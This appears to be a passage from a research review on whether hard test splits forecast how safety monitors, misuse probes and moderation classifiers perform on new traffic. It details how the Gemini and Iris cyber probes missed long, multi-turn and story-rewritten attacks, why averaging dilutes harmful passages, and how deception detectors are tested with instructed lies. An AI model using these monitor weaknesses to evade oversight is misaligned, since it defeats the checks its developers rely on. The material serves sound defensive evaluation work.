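The mean squared gap between the split and the new sample is about 0.031 for random splits, 0.015 for the longest sentences and 0.013 for Wasserstein splits. The paper reports 0.011 for Wasserstein splits, but its rows give 0.013. More than half of each figure comes from the swapped-words task. Without that task, the figures are about 0.015, 0.008 and 0.004. The order stays the same, but it is based on few tasks, one of which is measured in a different unit. The Wasserstein split was closest on four tasks, the longest sentences on two, and the random split on one.

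Even the Wasserstein splits predict error on new data only roughly, with a mean squared gap of 0.013, or a typical miss of about 0.11. A developer also can't correct them by subtracting a fixed margin. On the emoji task, the Wasserstein split made the model look worse than guessing, but the model beat guessing on new tweets.

The two tasks most like a probe's are identifying a word in a sentence and detecting swapped words, since both use a simple classifier on the output of a language model, BERT. Random splits were furthest off on these two. Søgaard and colleagues also put the sentences with the rarest words in the test set, which gave 0.339 and 0.731. These were closer to the results on new samples than the random splits were, but still too optimistic.

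New samples are hard to anticipate partly because a split can only rearrange data the developer already has. When Søgaard and colleagues trained the headline model on news from 1994 to 1998 instead of 1999 to 2003, it lost about half its advantage over a baseline that copies the first sentence. Among other changes in those years, newspapers increasingly wrote "US" instead of "U.S."

A simple distance measure would have given little indication of the higher error on the Xinhua articles. A classifier using only common words distinguished two sections of the *Wall Street Journal* data with 64% accuracy, and the *Journal* from Xinhua with 69%. Yet the share of error that the part-of-speech tagger failed to remove nearly doubled, from 0.038 to 0.073. Differences in how annotators labelled the two sources may explain some of that increase.

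### Splits forecast the changes they resemble

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied programs that divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. Their procedure had three steps:

1. Set aside 10% to 50% of a language's words as the new sample, either at random or adversarially, by making the word parts in the sample as different as possible from those in the rest.
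2. Split the remaining words into training and test sets at a ratio of nine to one, again either at random or adversarially.
3. Train four kinds of model, and compare their F1 on the test set with their F1 on the new sample.

The table shows how far the test set's F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) was from the new sample's, averaged over languages and models.

| How the test set was chosen | Random new sample | Adversarial new sample |
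|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.00 | 0.15 too optimistic |
| Adversarial split | 0.05 too pessimistic | 0.09 too optimistic |

The perfect forecast in the first cell was almost guaranteed, because a random test set and a random new sample drawn from the same list of words should give about the same score. The equivalent for a monitor would be deployment traffic that looks just like the data its developer collected. When the new sample differed systematically from the training data, the adversarial split gave the better forecast.

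The two studies are therefore compatible. Error on a harder split predicts error on new data that differs from the training data in a similar way. If a developer holds out the longest conversations, the monitor's error on them is a reasonable guide to its error when users start writing longer conversations, but a poor guide to its error when a new jailbreak spreads. In Søgaard and colleagues' translation task, none of the splits resembled a change of language pair, and the error on a new sample from a different pair was 0.813, compared with 0.63 to 0.65 on all the splits.

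Even the matching split in Liu and Dorr's experiment was too optimistic by 0.09. The most unusual words were probably already in the new sample, so the adversarial split could hold out only less unusual ones. A monitor's developer has the same problem if the strangest attacks are missing from the data.

Liu and Dorr had no data from separate domains, so their new samples all came from the original word lists. The experiment is therefore good evidence about matching a split to a known change, but weak evidence about data from a new source. An earlier study of 11 languages suggests which properties should match. In *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022) found that performance depended most on how many word parts the training and test sets shared and how similar their words were in complexity, and less on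 dataset size.

### Unfamiliar inputs and errors

Testing on inputs unlike the training data makes sense if most errors occur on them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) examines this assumption for runtime monitors, which reject an image classifier's predictions when they are likely to be wrong. A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so detecting unfamiliar images isn't the same as detecting errors. Yet researchers often judge these monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar images.

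Guérin and colleagues knew which images were unfamiliar, so they simulated a monitor that detects them perfectly. They tested it in 54 set-ups with three kinds of unfamiliar image: new types of object, altered images (blurred, brightened or pixelated), and adversarial attacks. With new types of object, the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most set-ups. It missed more with altered images and attacks.

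The 7% figure depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Every image of a new type of object counts as an error, because the classifier has no correct label to give it. Suppose a classifier gets 750 of 10,000 familiar images wrong, and the test adds 10,000 images of new objects. The perfect monitor misses 750 of the 10,750 errors, or 7%. If the test adds only 1,000 images of new objects, the same monitor misses 750 of 1,750 errors, or 43%. Where most inputs are familiar, the monitor could therefore miss a large share of the errors.

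Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the results depended on whether the monitors were judged on catching errors or on catching unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which rejects images whose activations fall outside the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images. A later study, *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), judges monitors by the errors they catch, whether or not the inputs are familiar.

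The argument also applies to safety monitors, although the numbers don't, because these monitors check image classifiers. A test set made only of unfamiliar prompts leaves out every mistake the monitor makes on familiar ones. Some of the unfamiliar prompts may also be easy, since Larson and Shah found that a very dissimilar test set can be no harder than a random one.

### Moderation tests with random samples

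Newer studies of content moderation are closer to a safety monitor's situation, because they compare selected test sets with random samples of real posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested publicly available hate-speech detectors on 240,000 annotated tweets, drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. Their average precision (another name for AUPRC) was 87.2% on HateCheck, whose examples test known weaknesses, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

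Much of this drop could come from the rarity of hate speech, which averaged 0.7% of the tweets. Average precision falls as hateful posts become rarer, even if the detector is equally good. *NaijaHate* (2024) suggests rarity as a reason for a similar gap on Nigerian Twitter, where 0.16% of tweets were hateful, compared with 31% of the examples in English hate-speech datasets.

Rarity is probably only part of the explanation. Political hate was much more common in the random tweets than in academic datasets for two thirds of the 12 languages and countries, and detectors missed it disproportionately often. Tonneau and colleagues also found that detectors did better on real tweets when the groups targeted in academic datasets more closely matched those targeted in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data had no significant relation to performance. With 12 data points,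 this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a test set predicts error on new data well when its contents resemble that data.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) report precision and recall separately in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, so the effect of harmful posts being rare can be removed. They labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 random posts and 1,000 "near-moderated" posts, which were the unflagged posts most similar to those Bluesky's own moderation had flagged. Four general-purpose models then judged the posts using Bluesky's policy. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the reported precision, recall and share of harmful posts.

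| Model | Recall, near-moderated | Recall, random | False positive rate, near-moderated | False positive rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 88% | 67% | 16% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 84% | 62% | 17% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 87% | 67% | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 86% | 58% | 18% | 4% |

Testing on the near-moderated posts overestimated false alarms and underestimated missed harm, probably because the harmless posts among them are hard negatives, while the harmful ones resemble well-known violations. The random sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so a measured recall of 67% is compatible with a true recall between about 48% and 81%. The difference in recall is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

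Recall estimates for Bluesky's own moderation system show how noisy such small samples are. Majumdar and colleagues put its recall on random posts at 12%, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) put it at 22%. Both estimates required samples that included unflagged posts, because flagged posts alone can show the system's precision but not how much it missed.

A detector of prompt injections, the instructions that attackers use to override an application's own, had errors in the same two directions. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained it on synthetic prompts and tested it in three ways:

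| Test | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 100% | 0% |
| Three types of attack held out | 65.7% | 5.7% |
| Separate collection written by people | 22.2% | 0% |

Holding out types of attack gave a much more realistic recall than the random split did, but that recall was still about three times the recall on the separate collection. That collection has only 60 attacks and 56 legitimate prompts.

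Akhi's held-out test also no longer predicted error on new data well once the detector had trained on part of it. Adding 24 examples of two held-out attack types to the training data raised accuracy on the remaining examples of those types and the test's harmless prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. But accuracy on new harmless prompts in the format of one of those attack types fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The original test contained no harmless prompts in that format, so it couldn't show the new false alarms.

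### Forecasting which system is better

A developer who only wants to choose between monitors needs to predict their ranking, not their error rates. Some evidence suggests that even ordinary tests predict rankings well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that, across many image models, accuracy on familiar data correlated strongly with accuracy on several kinds of new data, including satellite and wildlife photographs. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for images of tissue. If the strong correlation also held for monitors, a developer could rank them without a hard test.

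But a strong correlation over a wide range of models doesn't show which of two similar models will do better on new data. When Søgaard and colleagues removed the final layer of their part-of-speech tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample. The five text monitors tested on GuardZoo are a more relevant example. Their scores were nearly tied on familiar sources but far apart on unseen ones.

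Hard splits don't clearly rank systems better than random ones. In Liu and Dorr's experiment, the ranking on the test set matched the ranking on random new samples in 91.5% of cases with random splits and 90.3% with adversarial splits. On adversarial new samples, the rankings matched in 78.7% and 75.8% of cases. Adversarial splits predicted the scores on those samples better, but the ranking slightly worse. Matching the rankings was also fairly easy, because one kind of model led the others by a wide margin and Liu and Dorr counted two common rankings as the same.

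The moderation studies give mixed results. HateCheck greatly overstated average precision, but in all six languages it covers, the best of four detectors on HateCheck was also the best on random tweets. The best detector on the academic datasets was also the best on random tweets in four of those six languages. HateCheck was less reliable below first place, since the detector that came last on it in English and Spanish came second on the random tweets.

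Of the four models tested on Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 had the highest F1 on both near-moderated and random posts, while GPT-5.6 ranked third on near-moderated posts and last on random ones. All four had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, so that set gave no ranking.

A monitor's tendency to flag too much or too little may be easier to establish than its exact rank. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared five moderation models on seven benchmarks, and each model's tendency stayed the same when any one benchmark was left out and in all 200 random subsamples of 50 items per benchmark. This shows that the tendency is stable across existing benchmarks, which is weaker evidence than a test on new traffic.

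For probes, the choice of held-out data can matter more than the choice of probe. *Latent Undertow* (2026) ran leave-one-dataset-out tests of several probe designs on 29 datasets. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across held-out datasets, compared with about one point across the parts of an ordinary random split. If the datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the standard error of the average accuracy would be about 5 points with 29 datasets and about 16 with three. Testing every probe on the same datasets makes the comparison more precise, but a developer with only two or three held-out sources could still easily choose the wrong probe.

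Labelling a new source is expensive, and a ranking doesn't reveal the error rate. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, propose a way to estimate accuracy on new data without labels:

1. Measure how often pairs of models agree on familiar data and on the new data.
2. Fit a line that predicts agreement on the new data from agreement on familiar data.
3. Use the same line to predict a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on familiar data.

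This works because the lines for agreement and accuracy have nearly the same slope and intercept. In simplified form, if the line is new = 1.2 × familiar − 0.25, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data should have about 83% on the new data. The method is attractive because developers have plenty of unlabelled traffic, but it estimates overall accuracy rather than the miss rate. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, two monitors that flag nothing will agree on every conversation and be 99.9% accurate, so their agreement won't reveal that they miss every harmful one.

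## Which tests exposed the failures of misuse probes built for production

A hard test mainly predicts how a monitor will handle changes like those in the test, so a developer needs to know which changes break real monitors. The most detailed evidence comes from probes for cyber misuse at two companies. Kramár and colleagues built theirs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google put into production. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. Both teams fixed the threshold before testing on several kinds of held-out data, so readers can match each failure to the test that revealed it.

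### Nine test sets for the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on nine sets of prompts. The training, threshold-setting and test pools share no prompts, but some kinds of prompt appear in all three pools and others only in the test pool.

| Test set | Same kind in training | Same kind in threshold-setting |
|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes |
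| Short hard negatives | Yes | No |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No |
| Long ordinary coding requests | No | No |
| Long attacks | No | No |
| Published jailbreaks | No | No |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No |

The probes' developers left long prompts out of training to save money. When they trained one probe on long prompts, the cost rose 22-fold because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens no longer fit in the accelerators' memory.

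They also had to construct the long prompts:

1. Take a short request.
2. Have Gemini recall several code repositories related to it, and keep those with permissive licences.
3. Place the repositories before or after the request until the prompt nearly reaches Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

For attacks, Kramár and colleagues put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They built 2,147 long attacks but excluded 1,711 of them, about four in five, because the request also appeared in the short training data.

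### Why averaging hides a harmful passage

A plain average of the token scores gives a short request almost no weight in a very long prompt. An attention probe tries to avoid this by learning which tokens matter:

score = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here sⱼ is the score of token j and wⱼ is its weight, which the probe computes from the activations. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, and the probe gives each of them 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request gets 92% of the total weight. If 900,000 ordinary tokens surround it, it gets 1.1%, even though the probe still gives the most weight to the right tokens.

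The results fit this explanation. The attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks but 87.9% of long ones. A plain average missed 99.1% of the long attacks.

### Why taking a maximum invites false alarms

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probes replace the average with a maximum. Several parts of the probe, called heads, each score every token. The probe takes the highest score from each head and adds them up:

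score = Σₕ maxⱼ sₕⱼ

With a MultiMax probe, ordinary tokens can no longer dilute a harmful passage, and a version with 20 heads missed none of the long attacks. But every extra token in a benign prompt is another chance for a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the probe, a benign prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 59% of the time. In testing, the 20-head probe flagged 82.1% of ordinary long coding requests.

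A compromise is to average the scores within short windows of tokens and then take the maximum over all the windows. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments uses ten-token windows, with attention weights inside each window. If the weights are equal and the threshold is 0, a single alarming token that scores 8 among nine neighbours that score −2 gives a window average of −1, so the probe does not flag it. A ten-token passage in which every token scores 3 has an average of 3, so the probe flags it whatever the length of the prompt. A maximum over individual tokens would have scored the single token higher than the passage, at 8 against 3.

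The table gives error rates for the main designs.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short hard negatives flagged | Long ordinary coding requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 10.1% | 0.0% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
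| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| Ten-token windows, then maximum (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 1.2% |

Other groups have found the same two problems. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so they raise false alarms when sensitive terms appear in harmless text. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that its probes flagged "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit", and that harmless text around a high-stakes passage caused them to make errors.

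Several production designs therefore fall between the extremes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues smooth the token scores and train with a loss that puts most weight on the highest-scoring tokens. According to Alfano and colleagues' comparison of designs, the probe that Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI described in November 2026 uses attention with a decay.

### Which tests would have given a warning

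Only the tests with long attacks showed that the attention probe was unusable for long prompts. Kramár and colleagues also ran their probe designs on public classification tasks, with training and test data from the same source. The attention probe ranked at or near the top on these tasks, so ordinary tests like these would have favoured it. On short attacks, its miss rate was less than two percentage points above the selected probe's.

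The failure of the 20-head MultiMax probe is more surprising, because ordinary requests exposed it. The probe handled the short hard negatives better than most designs and flagged only 1.1% of short ordinary coding requests, but it flagged four out of five long ordinary requests. To a person, a routine coding question with repositories attached is no harder to judge than the same question alone, and much easier than an expert's borderline security question. A developer who had looked for difficult benign prompts and found only short ones would therefore have approved the probe.

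Most hardness criteria could not have exposed the probes' failures on long prompts, because ranking a pool by loss, rarity or human disagreement won't produce long prompts if the pool contains none. Someone first had to realise that users would send long prompts, and build some for the test set.

The threshold-setting data contained no long prompts, and this also affected which probes Kramár and colleagues tested. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on that data. MultiMax versions differed widely in test error, so some of the 82.1% may be due to bad luck in a selection that ignored prompt length. Across designs, the best version on the test data was often much better than the chosen one, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of threshold-setting data might close the gap.

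The attention probe's 87.9% miss rate comes from single requests padded almost to the limit with one kind of material, so it isn't an estimate of the miss rate on long traffic in general. The attacks called short have fewer than 10,000 tokens, and no test covered the lengths in between. In the worked example, the harmful request would still get 33% of the weight in a prompt of 20,000 tokens. How often the probe fails in use therefore depends on how many users send prompts of each length. Testing at several lengths would show where the failures begin.

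Some designs had also been selected partly for how well they handle long prompts. Kramár and colleagues found these designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search used some long prompts for scoring, although the resulting designs were never trained on them.

### Hard negatives written by experts

Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled the short hard negatives, which include questions about past incidents, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and queries from people on security training platforms. An ordinary sample of traffic would contain few of these, and a developer without security experience might label them wrongly.

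The short hard negatives exposed more failures in the text monitors than in the selected probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, and the probe both missed 8.6% of short attacks. But Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of the short hard negatives and the smaller Flash Lite flagged 25.5%, compared with the probe's 6.7%. On short ordinary requests, all three flagged between 0.3% and 0.7%. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on similar hard negatives, while the text monitors had only a prompt.

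The set is small. Nearly all its published percentages are consistent with a total of 149 prompts, so the selected probe's 6.7% would be ten false alarms. A set that size is enough to distinguish the selected probe from Flash Lite but not from most of the other probes.

### Conversations with several turns

The selected probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, about three times its miss rate on short attacks. These synthetic conversations begin harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. Unlike long prompts, multi-turn attacks did appear in the training data, but they made up only 41 of the 3,175 examples. Their inclusion was therefore not a good reason to expect the probe to perform well on them.

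The number of turns is a useful criterion, but only if the benign test conversations also have several turns. The probe that takes a moving average and then a maximum missed 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, far fewer than the selected probe. But it also flagged 75.4% of the multi-turn hard negatives, in which people discuss security for several turns without asking for anything malicious. It seems to have responded to the subject. It flagged only 16.8% of short hard negatives, so testing on those alone would have greatly underestimated its false positive rate on longer conversations.

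The selected probe had a false positive rate of 11.5% on multi-turn hard negatives. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 61 conversations, which would mean about seven false alarms. With so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%.

### Published jailbreaks were easier than plain attacks

Two test sets changed how the short attacks were presented. One applied a list of published jailbreaks to them. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story, and a second model checked that the story still drew a harmful reply.

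The selected probe missed 8.6% of the plain attacks, 2.4% of those with a published jailbreak and 42.5% of the stories. The jailbreaks made the attacks easier for this probe to catch, probably because a jailbreak is suspicious in itself. A developer who used them as the hard test would have measured a lower miss rate than on the plain attacks. But the plain average missed 70.5% of the same jailbreak set, so whether published jailbreaks are hard depends on the probe.

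Whether a kind of prompt was in the training data also poorly predicted where the selected probe failed. The probe did best on published jailbreaks and long attacks, which were both absent from training, and much worse on multi-turn attacks, which were present. This is partly because Kramár and colleagues had designed the probe with long prompts in mind. Leaving a source out of training shows how a probe performs on that source, but the result doesn't carry over to other sources, even for the same probe.

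### What a combined score conceals

To rank the designs, Kramár and colleagues combine all nine error rates into one weighted average. They give each false positive rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50, each miss rate a weight of 5 and each false positive rate on hard negatives a weight of 2. (The published averages actually match a weight of 2 for miss rates.)

On this measure, the attention probe scores 3.5% and the selected probe 2.6%, a gap of less than one percentage point, even though the attention probe misses 88% of long attacks and the selected probe misses 3%. The weights make sense for choosing a threshold, since ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. But the average makes the attention probe look only slightly worse, while an attacker who discovers its weakness on long attacks can exploit it every time. Reports therefore need to give the error rates for each test set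 separately.

### Iris on synthetic and deployment sessions

Iris is a small recurrent network, with about 350,000 parameters, built for agents that work through long sessions of requests, reasoning and tool use. At each token it updates a running summary of the session and produces a score, so it can use earlier context without averaging over the whole session. Alfano and colleagues divided every session into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each passage as harmful or harmless. An alert on any passage flags the session.

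Of the 52,387 training sessions, 27,994 came from deployment, 17,212 from a synthetic campaign and 7,181 from two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. In the synthetic campaign, one language model played an attacker who tried to get a second model to carry out a cyber task, and adapted when the second model refused.

The training and test sessions therefore came from the same sources. Alfano and colleagues kept related sessions on the same side of the split. They set one threshold to flag at most 1% of benign validation sessions and another to flag at most 5%.

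| Source of test sessions | Harmful sessions caught, 1% setting | Harmful sessions caught, 5% setting | Benign sessions flagged, 1% setting | Benign sessions flagged, 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% | 97.8% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 92.5% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 89.8% | 1.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 98.1% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

At the stricter setting, Iris missed 7.9% of harmful synthetic sessions and 27.3% of harmful deployment sessions. Testing only on synthetic sessions would have underestimated the miss rate on deployment sessions by a factor of more than three. The results for benign Gray Swan sessions are too uncertain to draw much from, since the 19.3% rate has a standard error of 8.6 points.

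Iris missed more harm and raised more false alarms on deployment sessions, so it separates harmful from benign sessions less well there. A different threshold wouldn't remove the gap. If scores had simply run lower on those sessions, Iris would have missed more harm but raised fewer false alarms.

The paper doesn't isolate the reason, but one visible difference is how early the harm starts. In about 93% of the harmful synthetic and vendor sessions, the first harmful passage begins within the first 8,000 tokens, although the median session in the whole test set has about 19,000. An artificial attacker pursues an objective from the start, while a real user may spend hours on legitimate work first or drift into something harmful.

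### What carried over and what didn't

Alfano and colleagues also trained probes on synthetic sessions alone, and compared them with probes trained on about the same number of passages from all the sources. They measured performance with a partial AUROC, which uses only false positive rates below 10%:

partial AUROC = ½ × (1 + (A − 0.005) / 0.095)

A is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate, from 0 to 10%. Partial AUROC rescales A so that chance gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Dividing A by 0.1 gives the average recall over that range, which is easier to interpret. For example, a partial AUROC of 0.698 means that A is 0.043 and average recall is 43%.

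The table gives the partial AUROC on single passages, with average recall in brackets. The other two probes are an attention probe and a small neural network that scores each token separately.

| Probe | Synthetic test, synthetic training | Synthetic test, mixed training | Deployment and vendor test, synthetic training | Deployment and vendor test, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.937 (88%) | 0.930 (87%) | 0.698 (43%) | 0.836 (69%) |
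| Separate tokens | 0.905 (82%) | 0.896 (80%) | 0.647 (33%) | 0.774 (57%) |
| Attention | 0.854 (72%) | 0.814 (65%) | 0.625 (29%) | 0.713 (45%) |

With synthetic training, Iris's average recall was 88% on new synthetic sessions and 43% on deployment and vendor sessions. Mixed training closed more than half of this gap and only slightly reduced recall on synthetic sessions. The three probes ranked in the same order in every column, so a purely synthetic test would have identified the best one but greatly overstated how well it works.

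Switching between real and simulated tools within the synthetic campaign hardly affected the probes' scores. In some sessions the agent's tools ran inside an isolated container, and in others a language model simulated their output. On sessions with real tools, a probe trained on simulated ones scored 0.892 and a probe trained on real ones scored 0.903, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. On sessions with simulated tools, the two training sets gave almost the same score.

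Switching between direct and adversarial requests lowered the score by at most 0.007. The largest drop, 0.029, came from training on sessions generated by DeepSeek V4.1 and testing on Beam's own. By comparison, adding deployment and vendor data to the training set raised Iris's score on those sources by 0.138.

Neither real tools nor adversarial wording would have revealed the probes' weakness on deployment data, although both seem to make a test harder. The sessions in each comparison still came from the same campaign, so they shared its attack objectives and artificial users. Developers can therefore probably use simulated tools without losing much, and put the resources they save into sessions from other sources.

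### Two false positive rates at one threshold

At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 6.9% of benign deployment sessions but only 0.56% of sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of work with coding agents. Both sets come from real users, but the rates differ by a factor of 12.

About 45% of the deployment sessions contain harm, so they can't be a random sample of traffic. The benign sessions are probably closer to hard negatives than to everyday work. A coding company would expect a false positive rate nearer to SWE-chat's, while a company that sells to security teams might see one closer to 6.9%. If a test set is described only as "deployment" or "real users", readers still need to know how the developer picked the sessions.

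In the synthetic campaign, Iris also became less accurate as more text preceded a passage, although it remained more accurate than the other monitors. Alfano and colleagues caution that the content of the sessions also changes with length, and only 29 sessions reach 128,000 tokens.

Very short inputs also caused problems. On CyberSecEval, a set of isolated requests, Iris caught 78.7% of the harmful ones at the 5% setting, compared with 94.7% of harmful requests in its main test. Iris had trained mostly on long sessions, whereas the Gemini probes trained on short prompts and failed on long ones, so neither short nor long inputs are inherently harder. The attention probe did much worse than Iris on passages in the main test but about as well on isolated requests.

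Iris also caught 93% of 1,282 successful attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had made on Beam. The attacker had no feedback from Iris, so this result is weak evidence of how Iris would perform against someone trying to evade it.

### Whole sessions or single passages

The probes scored lower, and differed more, on single passages than on whole sessions. Partial AUROC fell from 0.950 to 0.884 for Iris, from 0.939 to 0.835 for the separate-token probe, and from 0.930 to 0.786 for the attention probe. A session-level test counts flagging a harmful session as a success even if the wrong passage triggered the flag.

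Training on session labels widened the gap between session-level and passage-level scores. In one matched comparison, a probe trained with one label per session scored 0.958 on whole sessions and 0.641 on single harmful requests, while a probe trained on passages scored 0.947 and 0.900. Session-level testing is adequate if reviewers will read every flagged session. If the monitor has to interrupt the agent at the right moment, as Iris is meant to, only the passage-level test shows whether it works.

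### Labels from a language model

A language model produced all of Iris's training and test labels. It answered a series of questions about Reflection AI's cyber policy. When an answer was uncertain, it moved on to more specific questions or followed both possible answers. It labeled a passage only if every path led to the same verdict.

This rule could have removed the contested cases from the test, but it left fewer than 0.1% of the test passages unlabelled. People often disagree about borderline requests, so the low figure may reflect the model's overconfidence rather than clear cases.

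Some labels seem to be wrong. Iris flagged 21.0% of the passages labelled benign in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% of passages in wholly benign sessions. Alfano and colleagues read some of the flagged passages from harmful sessions, and many appeared to contain harm that the labelling model had missed. Iris's actual false positive rate on these passages may therefore be lower than measured.

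The labels also favour Iris over its competitors. At the 5% setting, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model prompted to act as a monitor, caught 72.7%. Iris learned from about a million labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, including any consistent mistakes. Kimi K3 had only a written policy, and the test counted an error whenever Kimi K3 was right and the label was wrong. People would need to relabel a sample of the disagreements, and some of the agreements, to find out how much of the 20-point lead is real.

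### Criteria that nobody compared

These results support testing on different lengths, numbers of turns and sources, but they can't show whether such tests expose more failures than tests based on the other hardness criteria. Neither team selected test examples by distance from the training data, likelihood, a model's loss or disagreement between people. Tests based on those criteria might have exposed the same failures, or others that both teams missed.

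At the 1% setting, Iris missed about 400 harmful deployment sessions. Someone with access to Alfano and colleagues' data could compare the hardness criteria directly by scoring every harmful deployment session on each criterion and checking which one ranks the missed sessions highest. The scores would have to come from models unrelated to Iris, or the loss-based criterion would have an unfair advantage.

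Both probes also detect cyber misuse, where attackers and defenders use many of the same techniques. Hard negatives may matter less for harms that few legitimate activities resemble. Averaging should dilute a short harmful passage in any domain, and He and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms from single words aren't specific to cybersecurity either. No comparable evidence shows whether the gap between synthetic and deployment data would be as large in other domains.

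OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for detecting a model's own misbehaviour that starts with activation probes. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to get past it. A developer can collect recorded incidents only after something has gone wrong.

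## What to test on when real failures are almost never seen

Developers have very few recorded incidents of deception or sabotage by an AI system, and they can't simply write more. A request for malware is harmful whoever wrote it, so the developer of a misuse classifier can invent examples. But whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, which the text alone often doesn't reveal.

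Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some goal. Without such examples, nobody can check whether a hardness criterion selects cases that resemble real deception. Developers use constructed cases instead, but there is a different reason to doubt that the model is deceiving anyone in each kind.

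In all of them, the model may be giving false answers by reflex rather than deceiving strategically, and a probe that detects strategic deception perfectly might not respond to a reflex at all. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting on a conditioned response. To tell reflex from strategy in a model, researchers have to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

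### Instructed lying and role-play

The easiest substitute for real failures is to tell a model to lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, kept trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. These lies are probably easier to detect than lies a model tells without being instructed to, because the instruction is in the context and a probe can respond to the instruction instead of the lie. To make the test harder for monitors that question the model afterwards, half of the lying prompts told the model to keep up the lie when challenged.

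A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If it did, a test that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie has the wrong label.

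Role-play has a different problem because the model may not be deceiving anyone. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance that counts as dishonest under the benchmark, but surrounded it with descriptions of its own posture and gaze, as in a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would most likely write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A probe that flags this answer may therefore be detecting fiction rather than deception, and it may be correct not to flag it.

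### Models trained to misbehave

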